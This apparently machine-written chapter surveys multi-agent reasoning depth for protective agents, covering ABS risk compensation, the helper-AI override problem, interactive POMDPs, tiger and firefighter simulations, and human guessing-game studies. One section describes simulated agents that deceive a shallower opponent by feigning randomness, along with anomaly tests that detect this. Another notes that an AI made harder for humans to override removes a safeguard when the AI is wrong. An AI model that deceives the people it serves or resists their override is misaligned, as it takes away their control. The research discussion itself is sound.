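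The best-known evidence on the other side comes from taxis in Munich. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) describe randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS, so that careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

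The drivers with ABS had slightly more accidents than the others, although they drove the same mileage in similar conditions. The psychologist Gerald Wilde, whose theory the study tested, gives the total as 747 accidents in his book *Target Risk* (1994) and says the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows only that the expected improvement failed to appear, not that ABS made the taxis more dangerous. Wilde adds that observers who rode along on 113 trips, without knowing which cars had ABS, saw the ABS drivers take sharper turns and keep to their lanes less accurately. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

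Taxi drivers may compensate more than most people because they brake all day and have many chances to learn what their brakes can do. Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners and received about 21,000 usable replies, which reported 1,684 accidents. After they adjusted for differences in drivers, mileage and cars, ABS was associated with 3% fewer accidents, with a 90% confidence interval from 12% fewer to 7% more. Men up to 55 had 16% fewer accidents with ABS, while women had 18% more, though the increase for women fell just short of statistical significance.

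Either compensation or ignorance could explain why the average benefit was so small. Many drivers knew little about ABS, and among those who had it, those who knew more reported fewer accidents. Hiding a safety device from its users would prevent them from compensating for it, but hiding ABS would probably also have stopped some drivers from using it properly.

Pfafferott lists conditions from an OECD expert group that make compensation more likely. Drivers have to notice the measure or know about it, and they adapt more when they get direct feedback on its effects, feel safer because of it, or can drive in new ways, such as faster. ABS meets these conditions better than a seat belt does, since a driver can feel the brakes work on any wet road, while a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. This fits the OECD group's verdicts, which were that adaptation to ABS was proven and its safety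 benefit was not, and the reverse for seat belts. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* starts from a similar hypothesis, that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for those that reduce injuries.

A protective agent that regularly and visibly rescues its user is more like anti-lock brakes than a seat belt. Its designers have some reason to expect the user to take more risks in response, but little reason to expect those risks to cancel the whole benefit.

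### A person who can override the agent

Someone who distrusts a protective agent may stop it from acting, as when the driver of a semi-autonomous car takes the wheel. By contrast, a driver who relies too much on good brakes still lets them work. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, call the problem of distrust the *helper-AI problem*. In their account, an AI and a human want the same outcomes but disagree about how likely different actions are to produce them, and they assume the AI is right.

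The AI moves first by committing to a *policy*, a rule for what it will do in each situation. The human knows this policy and chooses the best response to it according to their own mistaken model of the world. The human can override any of the AI's actions, but doing so takes effort, which reduces the payoff they share.

Suppose an AI must choose among three motorway lanes. Faster lanes save more time but are riskier, and an accident has a penalty of 100. The human believes that every lane is ten times as dangerous as it really is.

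| Lane | Value of time saved | True accident risk | True value of the lane | Value the human expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1% | 9 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.5% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Slow | 5 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 4 |

Suppose that overriding the AI subtracts 2 from the payoff. An AI that ignores the human's beliefs picks the fast lane. The human expects a payoff of 0 from staying there and 4 − 2 = 2 from forcing the car into the slow lane, so the human overrides the AI. The actual payoff is 4.9 − 2 = 2.9. The AI would have done better to adopt the human's mistaken beliefs and pick the slow lane itself, which would have given a payoff of 4.9.

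The middle lane is better still. The human would prefer the slow lane, but not by enough to make an override worthwhile, so the car stays in the middle and the true result is 7.5. The middle lane is the best one the human will tolerate, but an AI that plans only for the road would never choose it, because it isn't the best lane on anyone's view of the road.

If the human must decide whether to override before seeing the AI's choice, the AI can do slightly better by choosing at random. It can commit to taking the fast lane with a probability just under one third and the middle lane otherwise. The human then expects slightly more than 2 from leaving the AI alone, and so doesn't override it. The true result averages almost 8.

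Depth 1 is enough for all of this. The human treats the AI's announced policy as a fact about the car, and the AI predicts how the human will react to it. The regress ends there because the AI has committed to the policy, so the human doesn't need to guess what the AI will do.

The AI also doesn't need to know exactly how wrong the human is. The middle lane remains the best single choice as long as the human's estimate is between about 7.8 and 12.5 times the true risk. An earlier paper, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), found in experiments that an AI could be useful even when its beliefs about the human's model were inaccurate.

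Dimitrakakis and colleagues simulated a multi-lane highway and a small grid world where agents must find food and maintain a shelter. In both, AIs that took the human's mistaken model into account did considerably better than a naive AI that assumed the human's model was correct. When the penalty for overriding the AI was small, the naive AI did worse than a pair in which both agents used the human's mistaken model, as in the example above. As the penalty grew, the human interfered less, so the results approached the ideal.

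That last result depends on the AI being right about the risks. If the human is right instead, the middle lane is worth 3 and the slow lane 4, so the human loses 1 from the AI's steering. The loss can never exceed the penalty for overriding the AI, because the human would step in if it did. With a penalty of 2, this risk is modest. With a penalty of 5, the human would leave even the fast lane alone and lose 4. Making an agent harder to override therefore helps when the agent has the better model but otherwise removes a safeguard.

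Real assistants also have to learn about the person they are helping. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that infers a person's goals and biases while giving advice. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it did better when it allowed for biases. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a similar assistant that incurs a penalty each time it intervenes and none when it stays quiet.

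Some people stop listening to an assistant instead of overriding it. *When not to help* (2025) models a person who either follows the AI's advice, which is always correct, or ignores it and decides alone. Suppose the person follows the advice 70% of the time and, deciding alone, would be right 90% of the time on a familiar task and 50% of the time on an unfamiliar one. The advice raises those figures to 97% and 85%. If constant advice makes people pay less attention, an assistant may do more good by staying silent on familiar tasks, where its advice would help only a little.

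### Cars that plan around drivers' reactions

An automated car also has to deal with drivers who cannot override it but can react to it. A simple planner predicts the path of each nearby car and then finds a route that avoids those paths. It treats other drivers as moving obstacles, which is depth 0.

Suppose a self-driving car needs a 25-metre gap to change lanes in heavy traffic, and the gaps are all 15 metres. If it predicts that everyone will hold their speed, it will wait indefinitely. But if it signals and starts to edge over, the driver behind the gap may slow down by 2 metres per second, which would widen the gap to 25 metres in five seconds. The car's planner can find this option only if its forecast of the other driver depends on what the car does.

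Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues developed such a planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They first estimated what human drivers care about from examples of their driving. The planner calculates how a driver with those priorities would best respond to each plan the car considers, then chooses the plan with the best predicted result for the car. In simulation, the car developed some recognisable driving manners without being taught any. For example, it backed up slightly at a four-way stop to get a human driver to go first. It could also pull in front of a driver to make that driver slow down.

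This has the same structure as the helper-AI problem, with braking or swerving in place of the override. The car acts as if it goes first and the human responds to its plan. The simulated driver does not account for how the car would react to a refusal, so the driver is at depth 0 and the car at depth 1.

A real driver behind the 15-metre gap may well ask what the automated car will do if nobody makes room. The driver could conclude that it will back off, and so hold speed. The two could then collide, like the narrow-road drivers who each expect the other to swerve. The car needs to be able to abandon the manoeuvre if the gap does not open, which is also the right precaution against a driver looking at a phone.

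Always giving way does not solve the problem either. Drivers who learn that automated cars always brake for them could start pulling out in front of those cars more often. They would be compensating for the cars' caution much as the Munich taxi drivers compensated for their own brakes, and passengers in the automated cars would bear part of the risk.

### An adversary that reasons one level deeper

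The drivers and overriding users discussed so far respond to what the protective agent does, but an adversary can also act to change what the agent believes. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with simulated agents built on interactive POMDPs. Its main example is a bargaining game repeated over 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing for the round.

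The receiver reasons at depth 1 and believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers. The other two want to keep at least 10% and at least 50%, respectively. Both open with an offer near zero and raise it when the receiver rejects it. The receiver should therefore reject low offers from these two types to get higher ones, but accept any offer from the random type, because rejecting it achieves nothing.

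A sender at depth 2 can simulate this reasoning and pretend to be random. It starts with a fairly generous offer, which the two bargaining types would hardly ever make. If their choices are as noisy as the receiver's, they open with an offer of half the money about 0.4% of the time, while a random sender does so 9% of the time. That offer multiplies the odds that the sender is random by about 21. The sender can then drop to offers of 0.2, which barely change the receiver's mind because a bargaining type would open with them almost as often as a random sender would.

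In the simulations, the receiver believed throughout the game that the sender was random. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its minimum share. Watching for longer doesn't help the receiver, because updating beliefs only moves probability between the types it already considers, and those don't include a sender who is pretending to be random.

Alon and colleagues find the same pattern in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. One of two payoff tables applies throughout, and only the row player knows which. Each table shows what the column player pays the row player in each round.

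| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player at depth 0 prefers the top row in table 1 and the bottom row in table 2. A column player at depth 1 can therefore infer from the row which table applies and choose the column where it loses nothing. A row player at depth 2 exploits this by playing the bottom row in table 1. The column player concludes that table 2 applies, chooses the left column and loses 4.

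A column player at depth 3 recognises the trick and chooses the right-hand column, where the row player loses 2 each time it plays the bottom row. The deceiver now cannot explain this choice, so it attributes it to random noise and keeps losing.

### Noticing the deception without understanding it

An agent can notice that its predictions are failing even if it cannot explain why. Alon and colleagues build this ability into a model called ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is read "aleph"). The shallower agent uses two tests to check the opponent's behaviour against each type it knows.

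One test checks whether the opponent's actions look typical of that type. The agent simulates many games against the type and compresses each sequence of actions with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. The real sequence fails the test if it compresses much more or much less than most of the simulated ones.

This catches something that ordinary belief updating misses. A random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.2 ten times in a row as to make any other particular series of ten offers, so the repetition alone does not make "random" less probable. But nearly all the series that a random sender produces are far more varied than that. (In the payoff-table game, where a simple player's actions follow a steadier pattern, the agent compares how often each action occurs.)

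The other test compares the agent's total reward with what it would have earned against that type in simulation. A deceiver profits at the agent's expense, so this test tends to detect a successful deception even when the individual actions look normal. The agent cannot use it in the payoff-table game, because neither player sees payoffs until the end.

Once a type fails either test, the agent rules it out for good. When it has ruled out every type, it concludes that it faces someone outside its model and switches to a fallback policy that doesn't use its forecasts. In the bargaining game, the receiver refuses all further offers, which costs both it and the sender money. In the payoff-table game, the agent picks the row whose worst payoff is highest.

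The refusal works mainly as a threat. The deeper sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning, including its tests, so it knows what will trigger them. It still pretends to be random, but it now has to vary its offers and give the receiver roughly what a random sender would. In the runs that Alon and colleagues illustrate, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. With most settings, the sender that wanted to keep at least half the money preferred not to play. In the payoff-table game, the row player at depth 2 went back to playing honestly, and both players ended up with 0.

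A narrower gap can still leave the receiver worse off. Against the sender with the lower minimum, some test settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no tests. If the aim is to protect the receiver's reward rather than make the division fairer, those settings are worse than letting the receiver be deceived.

Strict tests can also cause false alarms. Against a truly random sender, they often led the receiver to refuse good offers for the rest of the game. Such a sender offers half the money on average, so a false alarm after the third round loses the receiver about 4.5 of the 6 units it could have had. Ruling types out permanently makes false alarms more likely. If each round's check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly excluding the true type, the chance of at least one such error in 12 rounds would be 46%. Looser tests avoid this but make deception easier,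 and Alon and colleagues found no setting that was best against all the senders.

The agent also cannot tell from an alarm what set it off. The opponent may reason more deeply than the agent assumed, but it may also reason less deeply, have made a mistake, or be an ordinary opponent whose habits the agent guessed wrongly. It may even be unexpectedly generous, since the reward test as described also fails when the agent earns too much. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, so that the agent could respond less drastically to weak evidence. They also consider having the agent reason more deeply after an alarm, but warn that this could lead to a resource-intensive arms race.

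The choice of fallback depends on what the adversary wants. Refusing to deal hurts a sender who needs the receiver's agreement. But if a website's intrusion detector responds to every alarm by blocking all visitors, an attacker who wants the site offline would try to cause false alarms.

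## What do interactive POMDPs show about predicting strategic co-actors?

In the bargaining game of *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the sender and receiver both plan with an interactive POMDP. The guards and drivers in earlier examples assumed that the other agent reasoned at one particular depth and responded to that. An agent with an interactive POMDP can also update its beliefs about the other agent as it observes more, and calculate how much a better forecast would improve its decisions.

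### Planning alone

An ordinary POMDP describes a single agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. It consists of the possible states, the agent's actions, the observations it might make, and three functions. The transition function T gives the probability that an action turns one state into another. The observation function O gives the probability of each observation, and the reward function R gives a score to each action in each state. The agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

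b′(s′) = β · O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where the sum runs over all the earlier states s. The sum predicts how the world has changed. The factor O then favours the states that make the observation likely, and β rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the moves it has left. That total includes the benefit of being better informed later.

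The standard illustration is the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door scores 10 and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1, and it hears the tiger growl from the correct side 85% of the time. One growl from the left makes it 85% likely that the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 97% and the average value of opening that door to 6.7. On its last move, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is.

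Now suppose someone else can open the doors too. An ordinary POMDP can represent this person only as noise, a fixed chance that a door opens on each move.

### Adding a model of the other agent

In the interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, agent *i* keeps a belief about *interactive states*, each of which pairs a physical state with a model of the other agent, *j*. The set of interactive states is IS_i = S × M_j, where S is the set of physical states and M_j is the set of possible models of *j*. One interactive state in the tiger game might be "the tiger is on the left, and *j* is 85% sure that it is on the right".

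Agent *i* can use two kinds of model to predict agent *j*. A *subintentional* model predicts what *j* will do without attributing beliefs or goals to it. For example, *i* might assume that *j* chooses all its actions equally often, or that *j* has fixed habits which *i* can learn by counting. The TCAS model of a pilot who always responds within five seconds is also subintentional. An *intentional* model consists of *j*'s belief and its *frame*, which covers what *j* can do, what it can perceive and what it wants. Agent *i* then predicts that *j* will do whatever is best given that belief and frame. *j*'s belief may itself be about *i*, which is how the nesting starts.

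Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly change or observe another's model. An agent can therefore influence another only by changing something the other can notice, and it has to infer the other's beliefs from what happens in the world.

### Do the assumptions suit a protective agent?

Both assumptions fit a protective agent that acts on a shared environment, as when a pilot pulls on the controls or a car edges into a gap. They also fit spoken warnings, since the listener hears the warning and decides what to make of it. They allow a protector to change what the other agent can perceive, as long as the model treats the equipment involved as part of the physical state. The technicians in Zurich made such a change when they disabled the controller's visual alert.

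*Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) describes a defender that cannot observe an attacker's intentions, so it uses decoys to encourage actions that reveal them. In simulations and on a real computer, it identified attackers' intentions much more accurately than defenders that did not engage the attacker or that deployed every decoy at once.

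The first assumption fails when the protector's job is to repair the other agent. An engineer who retrains a faulty program, or an overseer that resets a program's goals, directly changes that program's model. The standard belief update cannot represent this because it revises *j*'s beliefs but keeps *j*'s frame fixed. It could represent a driver who learns what anti-lock brakes can do, but not one who starts to enjoy driving fast.

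The second assumption fails when the protector can inspect the other agent's plan. An overseer may be able to read a program's instructions, and in the helper-AI problem the human knows the AI's policy from the start. This usually makes the protector's task easier, since it has less to infer.

### Building the levels from the bottom

If *i*'s model of *j* contains *j*'s model of *i*, and so on without end, *i* can in general only approximate the correct belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a finite version, which they build up in levels (the same as depths), starting from 0. A level-0 belief covers physical states only, and a level-0 agent solves an ordinary POMDP, treating the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 belief covers physical states and level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 belief covers physical states and models up to level 1, and so on.

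An agent's level in an interactive POMDP is the maximum depth to which it can model other agents' reasoning. A level-2 agent *i* can give some probability to another agent *j* being at level 1, some to level 0 and some to *j* following a fixed habit, and then learn from *j*'s behaviour which is right. To predict *j* under any of the intentional models, which treat *j* as a planner, *i* has to solve *j*'s planning problem as *j* would see it, which is why each extra level adds so much computation.

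### Updating a belief about a belief

After each move, *i* has to revise its view of the world and its view of what *j* now believes. It does this in four steps:

1. For each model of *j* that it considers possible, *i* works out what *j* would have done.
2. It predicts how *j*'s action and its own changed the world, and what *j* might have observed as a result.
3. For each possible observation, it updates *j*'s belief as *j* itself would.
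4. It compares all these possibilities with its own observation and adjusts their probabilities.

If *i* knows *j*'s frame and is uncertain only about its belief b_j, the full formula is

b_i′(s′, b_j′) = β · Σ b_i(s, b_j) · Σ Pr(a_j | b_j) · T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) · O_i(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j) · Σ O_j(o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) · τ(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′)

The three sums run over the earlier interactive states, *j*'s possible actions and *j*'s possible observations. τ is 1 if *j* would update its belief from b_j to b_j′ after taking action a_j and observing o_j, and 0 otherwise. At higher levels, computing τ requires running the same procedure on *j*'s belief about *i*.

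Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi demonstrate the update with a two-agent tiger game. Each agent can listen or open a door, and if either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. Each agent hears growls with 85% accuracy, as before. An agent that listens also hears a creak from the correct door 90% of the time if the other agent opened one, and silence 90% of the time if the other agent only listened.

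Suppose that neither agent knows where the tiger is, and *i* knows that *j* doesn't know. Agent *i* listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. An agent at 50% should listen, so *i* concludes that *j* listened too. *j* must then have heard a growl from one side or the other, and is now 85% sure of that side. This leaves four possibilities:

| Tiger's true side | Side *j* now favours | Probability before *i* counts its own growl | Probability after |
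|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 42.5% | 72.25% |
| Left | Right | 7.5% | 12.75% |
| Right | Left | 7.5% | 2.25% |
| Right | Right | 42.5% | 12.75% |

Adding the first two rows gives an 85% chance that the tiger is on the left, the same as in the single-agent game. Adding the first and third gives a 74.5% chance that *j* also thinks so. Although *i* observed only silence from *j*, it has learned something about *j*'s belief, because *j* probably heard the same growl.

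If the same thing happens a second time and one move remains, *i* can usefully predict what *j* will do. There is a 70% chance that *j* heard two growls from the left and will open the right-hand door, a 26% chance that it heard one from each side and will listen again, and a 4% chance that it will open the left-hand door. A protective agent could use the same reasoning to predict when a colleague is about to act on an alarm they can both hear.

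In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) work through the same example with a small random sample of interactive states instead of the full set. They also apply the method to a drone searching for a person who may move to avoid it. The drone tracks where the person might think the drone is.

### How much is the forecast worth?

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare a level-1 agent with a level-0 agent that treats *j* as noise. Agent *i* starts with no idea where the tiger is or what *j* believes. If every belief *j* could hold is equally likely, there is a 10% chance that *j* is sure enough to open the left door, a 10% chance that it is sure enough to open the right one, and an 80% chance that it will listen. The level-0 agent assumes these probabilities on every move.

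The level-1 agent starts from the same ignorance but updates its forecast. After it has listened once and heard a growl from the left and no creak, with two moves remaining, it predicts a 96.6% chance that *j* will listen, a 2.5% chance that *j* will open the right door and a 0.9% chance that *j* will open the left one. It expects *j* to listen because, at that point, *j* usually does better to listen again and open a door on its last move.

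With one move to plan, the two agents expect the same reward. With two, the level-1 agent expects more because it accounts for how many moves *j* has left. With three, its advantage is larger because it also tracks *j*'s belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi plot these gains without stating their size, but we can estimate them roughly. Suppose *i* plans to listen twice, then open a door if both growls came from the same side and listen again if they did not. This plan would be worth 2.7 if nobody else could open a door, 1.0 if there were a 20% chance that *j* opens one between the two growls, and 2.4 if that chance were 3.4%, as the level-1 agent forecasts.

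The level-0 and level-1 agents follow the same plan here, so they would earn the same amount. The level-0 agent expects 1.4 less only because it is too pessimistic. A better forecast increases the reward only when it changes what the agent does.

Modeling *j* can change what *i* does after hearing a door creak. Suppose *i* is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and both the level-0 and level-1 versions of *i* put the chance that *j* opens a door at 20%. Agent *i* listens twice, hearing a creak and a growl from the right the first time and another growl from the right the second time. The level-1 agent concludes from the creak that *j* probably opened a door, which would have moved the tiger and made *i*'s original belief out of date. It also knows that *j* would have lost track of the tiger and would now listen. It becomes about 95% sure that the tiger is on the right, so opening the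 left-hand door has an expected reward of about 5. The level-0 agent, whose noise model ignores creaks, becomes only 89% sure. It needs to be 90% sure to open the door, so it listens again, which reduces its reward by 1.

Protective agents often face a version of this problem. A colleague's correction can make an earlier instrument reading out of date, and an agent that notices the correction knows to discount the reading. Handling this does not always require depth 1. A designer could give the level-0 agent a rule that a creak means the tiger has probably moved, and the agent would recover much of the difference without representing *j*'s beliefs.

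The tiger game is also a mild test, because *j*'s actions do not directly affect *i*'s reward. In the two-guard example, each agent's correction changes the error the other is trying to remove, so a wrong forecast is likely to matter more.

### Comparing depths on the road and against opponents

Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, tested a simpler model called the *nested MDP*. An MDP is a POMDP in which the agent can see the true state. In a nested MDP, every agent sees the state and assumes the others do too, so no agent has to track anyone's beliefs about the world. At depth 0, an agent assumes the other agent acts at random. At higher depths, it predicts the other agent's actions using a mixture of the models from all lower depths.

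The test was a simulated road intersection on a 7 × 7 grid. An automated car travelling north had to cross the path of a car travelling east, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 100 for an accident. The other car followed a script meant to imitate a sensible human driver. It estimated how likely each of its actions was to cause an accident on the next move, assuming the automated car acted at random, and usually chose one of the safest.

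Over 800 crossings, the automated car had lower average costs at depths 1 and 2 than at depth 0. Moving from depth 0 to depth 1 probably helped because the scripted driver was roughly at depth 0, so a depth-1 forecast of it was nearly right. The experiment is a weaker test of depth 2, since the scripted driver never considered what the automated car might be predicting.

Hoang and Low compared a full I-POMDP with *I-POMDP Lite*, a version that needs less computation. An I-POMDP Lite agent is uncertain about the state but assumes that its opponent can see it. The full and Lite agents both reasoned at depth 1 and played zero-sum games against depth-0 opponents, so both correctly assumed their opponents' depth. Only some of the opponents could see the state.

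| Agent | Moves it planned ahead | Average reward against an opponent with a partial view | Average reward against an opponent that saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.22 | 15.18 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 |

The full I-POMDP agent modeled its opponent as having a partial view, and lost heavily when the opponent could see more. Its short planning horizon is unlikely to be the main reason, because I-POMDP Lite won comfortably when it planned only one move ahead. Knowing how deeply an opponent reasons is therefore of limited use to an agent that is wrong about what the opponent can see. The controller at Überlingen made a related mistake when he assumed that the Tupolev's crew had only his instruction to consider.

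I-POMDP Lite also did better against the opponents that the full model was designed for. The full model ran out of memory when planning three moves ahead. In this game, a simpler model of the opponent left more computation for planning, which helped more than modeling the opponent in detail.

Hoang and Low also prove that the reward an agent loses through bad forecasts is at most proportional to its largest forecasting error. This suggests that small errors do little damage, but the guarantee is very loose. With this experiment's settings, it rules out the worst possible result only if every probability the agent predicts is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the truth.

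### Firefighters who cannot talk

Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, studied fellow protectors by simulating wildfires with 40 to 50 firefighters, on the ground or in helicopters, who could not communicate. A small fire required at least 10 firefighters acting together, a large one 20 and a huge one 30. Firefighters also had to leave temporarily to refill when they ran out of suppressant, so each had to predict which others were present as well as what they would do.

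Eck and colleagues compared a planner at depth 1 (their level 2) with a nested MDP at depth 0 (their level 1). The depth-1 planner earned significantly more in four of the five scenarios and about the same in the fifth. The two planners also differed in how they handled uncertainty and searched for plans, so depth may not explain the whole gap.

In the scenario with the most shared fires, the depth-0 firefighters never put one out. The layout was symmetrical, so nothing in their model favoured one fire over another, and they behaved randomly. The depth-1 firefighters did better, although they all appear to have used the same planner, which assumed that everyone else was at depth 0, so each probably underestimated its colleagues.

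Each depth-1 firefighter could model a random sample of its colleagues and assume that the rest behaved similarly. A firefighter with 50 colleagues has to model 34 of them to estimate, with 95% confidence, the share choosing a given action to within 10 percentage points, or 18 to estimate it to within 20 points.

In four of the five scenarios, the firefighters did better when they modelled fewer colleagues. They had a fixed 5 or 20 seconds to plan and could use the time they saved to simulate more possible futures. In the symmetrical scenario, modelling fewer colleagues also helped them concentrate on the same fire, because an incomplete sample made one fire look more popular than another. Modelling fewer colleagues made the results worse only in the simplest scenario, which had one shared fire and one type of firefighter.

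### Learning the levels through training

More recent work often uses the I-POMDP to describe a problem and trains a neural network to solve it. For instance, *ToMCAT* (2025) uses the formalism for agents that adapt to their teammates, but doesn't require nested beliefs. It allows any representation of a teammate's private information, including a simple prediction of future behaviour.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) keep the nesting but build it into the training. Their agents play a cooking game in which two players must prepare one of three recipes without talking. Each player can reach only some of the ingredients, so both must choose the same recipe. They wrote level-0 agents that always follow one recipe, trained level-1 agents with these partners, and then trained a level-2 agent with the level-1 agents. At each stage, only the new agents learned. The levels match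 the depths used here, although the trained agents do not calculate beliefs explicitly.

The level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5% of episodes. Waiting works well when the partner has already chosen, but two agents that both wait for each other can get stuck, like a group of depth-1 agents in the volunteer's dilemma. The level-2 agent learned to commit first, and did so in 79.6% of episodes with level-1 partners. When it did, the partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time.

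Biswas and colleagues also trained five existing types of adaptive agent in both ways and tested all of them with unfamiliar level-1 partners.

| Type of agent | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

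All six agent types improved, and in comparisons across partners the gain was statistically significant for all but PACE and LILI. So the benefit came from the training partners, not from one particular design. The existing agents had succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, so a test with such partners would have missed the problem.

The level-2 agent behaved differently when its partners could each make only some of the recipes. It often picked up one ingredient and held it, apparently to see how the partner would react. Partners who could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who could not. When the ingredient turned out to be unsuitable, the agent switched to a different recipe 61% of the time. It succeeded in 21% of the episodes in which it switched and in none of those in which it did not.

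Training two agents together, the more obvious method, gave much worse results with unfamiliar partners. These agents succeeded every time with their own training partner but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs. They had developed habits that no other agents shared, sometimes even when both agents preferred the same recipe. A protective agent that must work with people it has never met cannot rely on such habits.

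Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% when the same people played with PACE trained on fixed partners. Participants rated NestRL as more adaptive. The two agents differed in both design and training, but the simulations suggest that training accounted for most of the improvement, since PACE did as well as NestRL after the same training. The result shows that an agent trained for depth-1 partners worked well with these people, but not that people reason at depth 1.

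These experiments stop at level 2. Two level-2 agents would presumably both try to lead, and might choose different recipes. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) criticises I-POMDPs in general for stopping at a finite level. It adds that researchers had tested the approximate methods it reviews only on simple games with discrete states, whereas cars and aircraft move continuously.

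### Choosing the level

An I-POMDP gives the best action for an agent with a particular level and starting beliefs, but it provides no method for choosing the level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also leave open how an agent should assign initial probabilities to its models of the other agent.

Because a level is a maximum, setting it somewhat too high need not cause a depth mismatch. Suppose a guard in the two-guard example can reason to depth 2 and thinks its partner is equally likely to be at depth 0 or depth 1. It expects the partner to correct 8 or 1.6, an average of 4.8, so it corrects (10 − 4.8)/1.25 = 4.16. If the partner then corrects 8, the guard learns that the partner is at depth 0. Next time, the partner corrects 8 again and the guard corrects 1.6, for a nearly perfect total of 9.6. If the guard had always assumed depth 1, the total would have stayed at 14.72.

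Setting the level too low is harder to fix. If the partner corrects 6.72 because it expects a depth-1 colleague, neither of the guard's models predicts this. If people's corrections vary a little, the guard will probably interpret the 6.72 as an imprecise 8 and correct 1.6. The total is then 8.32, which is not bad, but the guard has misunderstood its partner, and more observations would not fix that, as with the receiver in the bargaining game.

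How much harm such a mistake does depends largely on what the deeper agent wants. The sender in that game used its extra depth to deceive the receiver. *ℵ-IPOMDP* points out that in a cooperative game, a deeper agent often uses its influence to reveal information, since it has no reason to hide anything from a partner with the same goal. Reasoning one level too low is therefore less risky among fellow protectors than against an attacker.

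Raising an agent's level of reasoning would protect it from one particular deceiver but not from one who reasons more deeply. No agent can model every possible opponent, including those that model it completely. A designer therefore needs evidence from outside the framework about how deeply the people and programs the agent will meet reason.

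## How deeply do people and language models reason about one another?

Much of the evidence about people comes from a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Random guesses average 50, so researchers usually count 50 as the level-0 guess. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess two-thirds of that, or 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22, and one who expects 22 should guess 15. If everyone repeated this reasoning indefinitely, they would all guess 0, the game's only equilibrium.

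Players at different levels guess different numbers, so a guess shows roughly how far the player reasoned. Levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to depths 0, 1 and 2, and level 0 has no corresponding depth.

### Nagel's guessing game

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. Their first guesses averaged 36.7. Almost half were close to 33 or 22, and at most 10% were at level 3 or above. Nobody guessed 0. About 10% guessed more than 67, although two-thirds of the average cannot be that high.

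The best guess in the first round would have been about 25. A player at level 2 (depth 1) therefore came close to winning, while one who played the equilibrium would have lost.

The number of reasoning steps counted depends on the assumed starting point. If the target is half the average, a guess of 25 is one step from 50 but two steps from 100, where a player who reasoned by ruling out impossible averages would start. Nagel also ran versions of the game with targets of one-half and four-thirds of the average, and found that a starting point of 50 explained the guesses better than 100 across all three versions. In the four-thirds version, for example, every step from 100 leads back to 100, so starting there cannot explain why guesses clustered at lower numbers.

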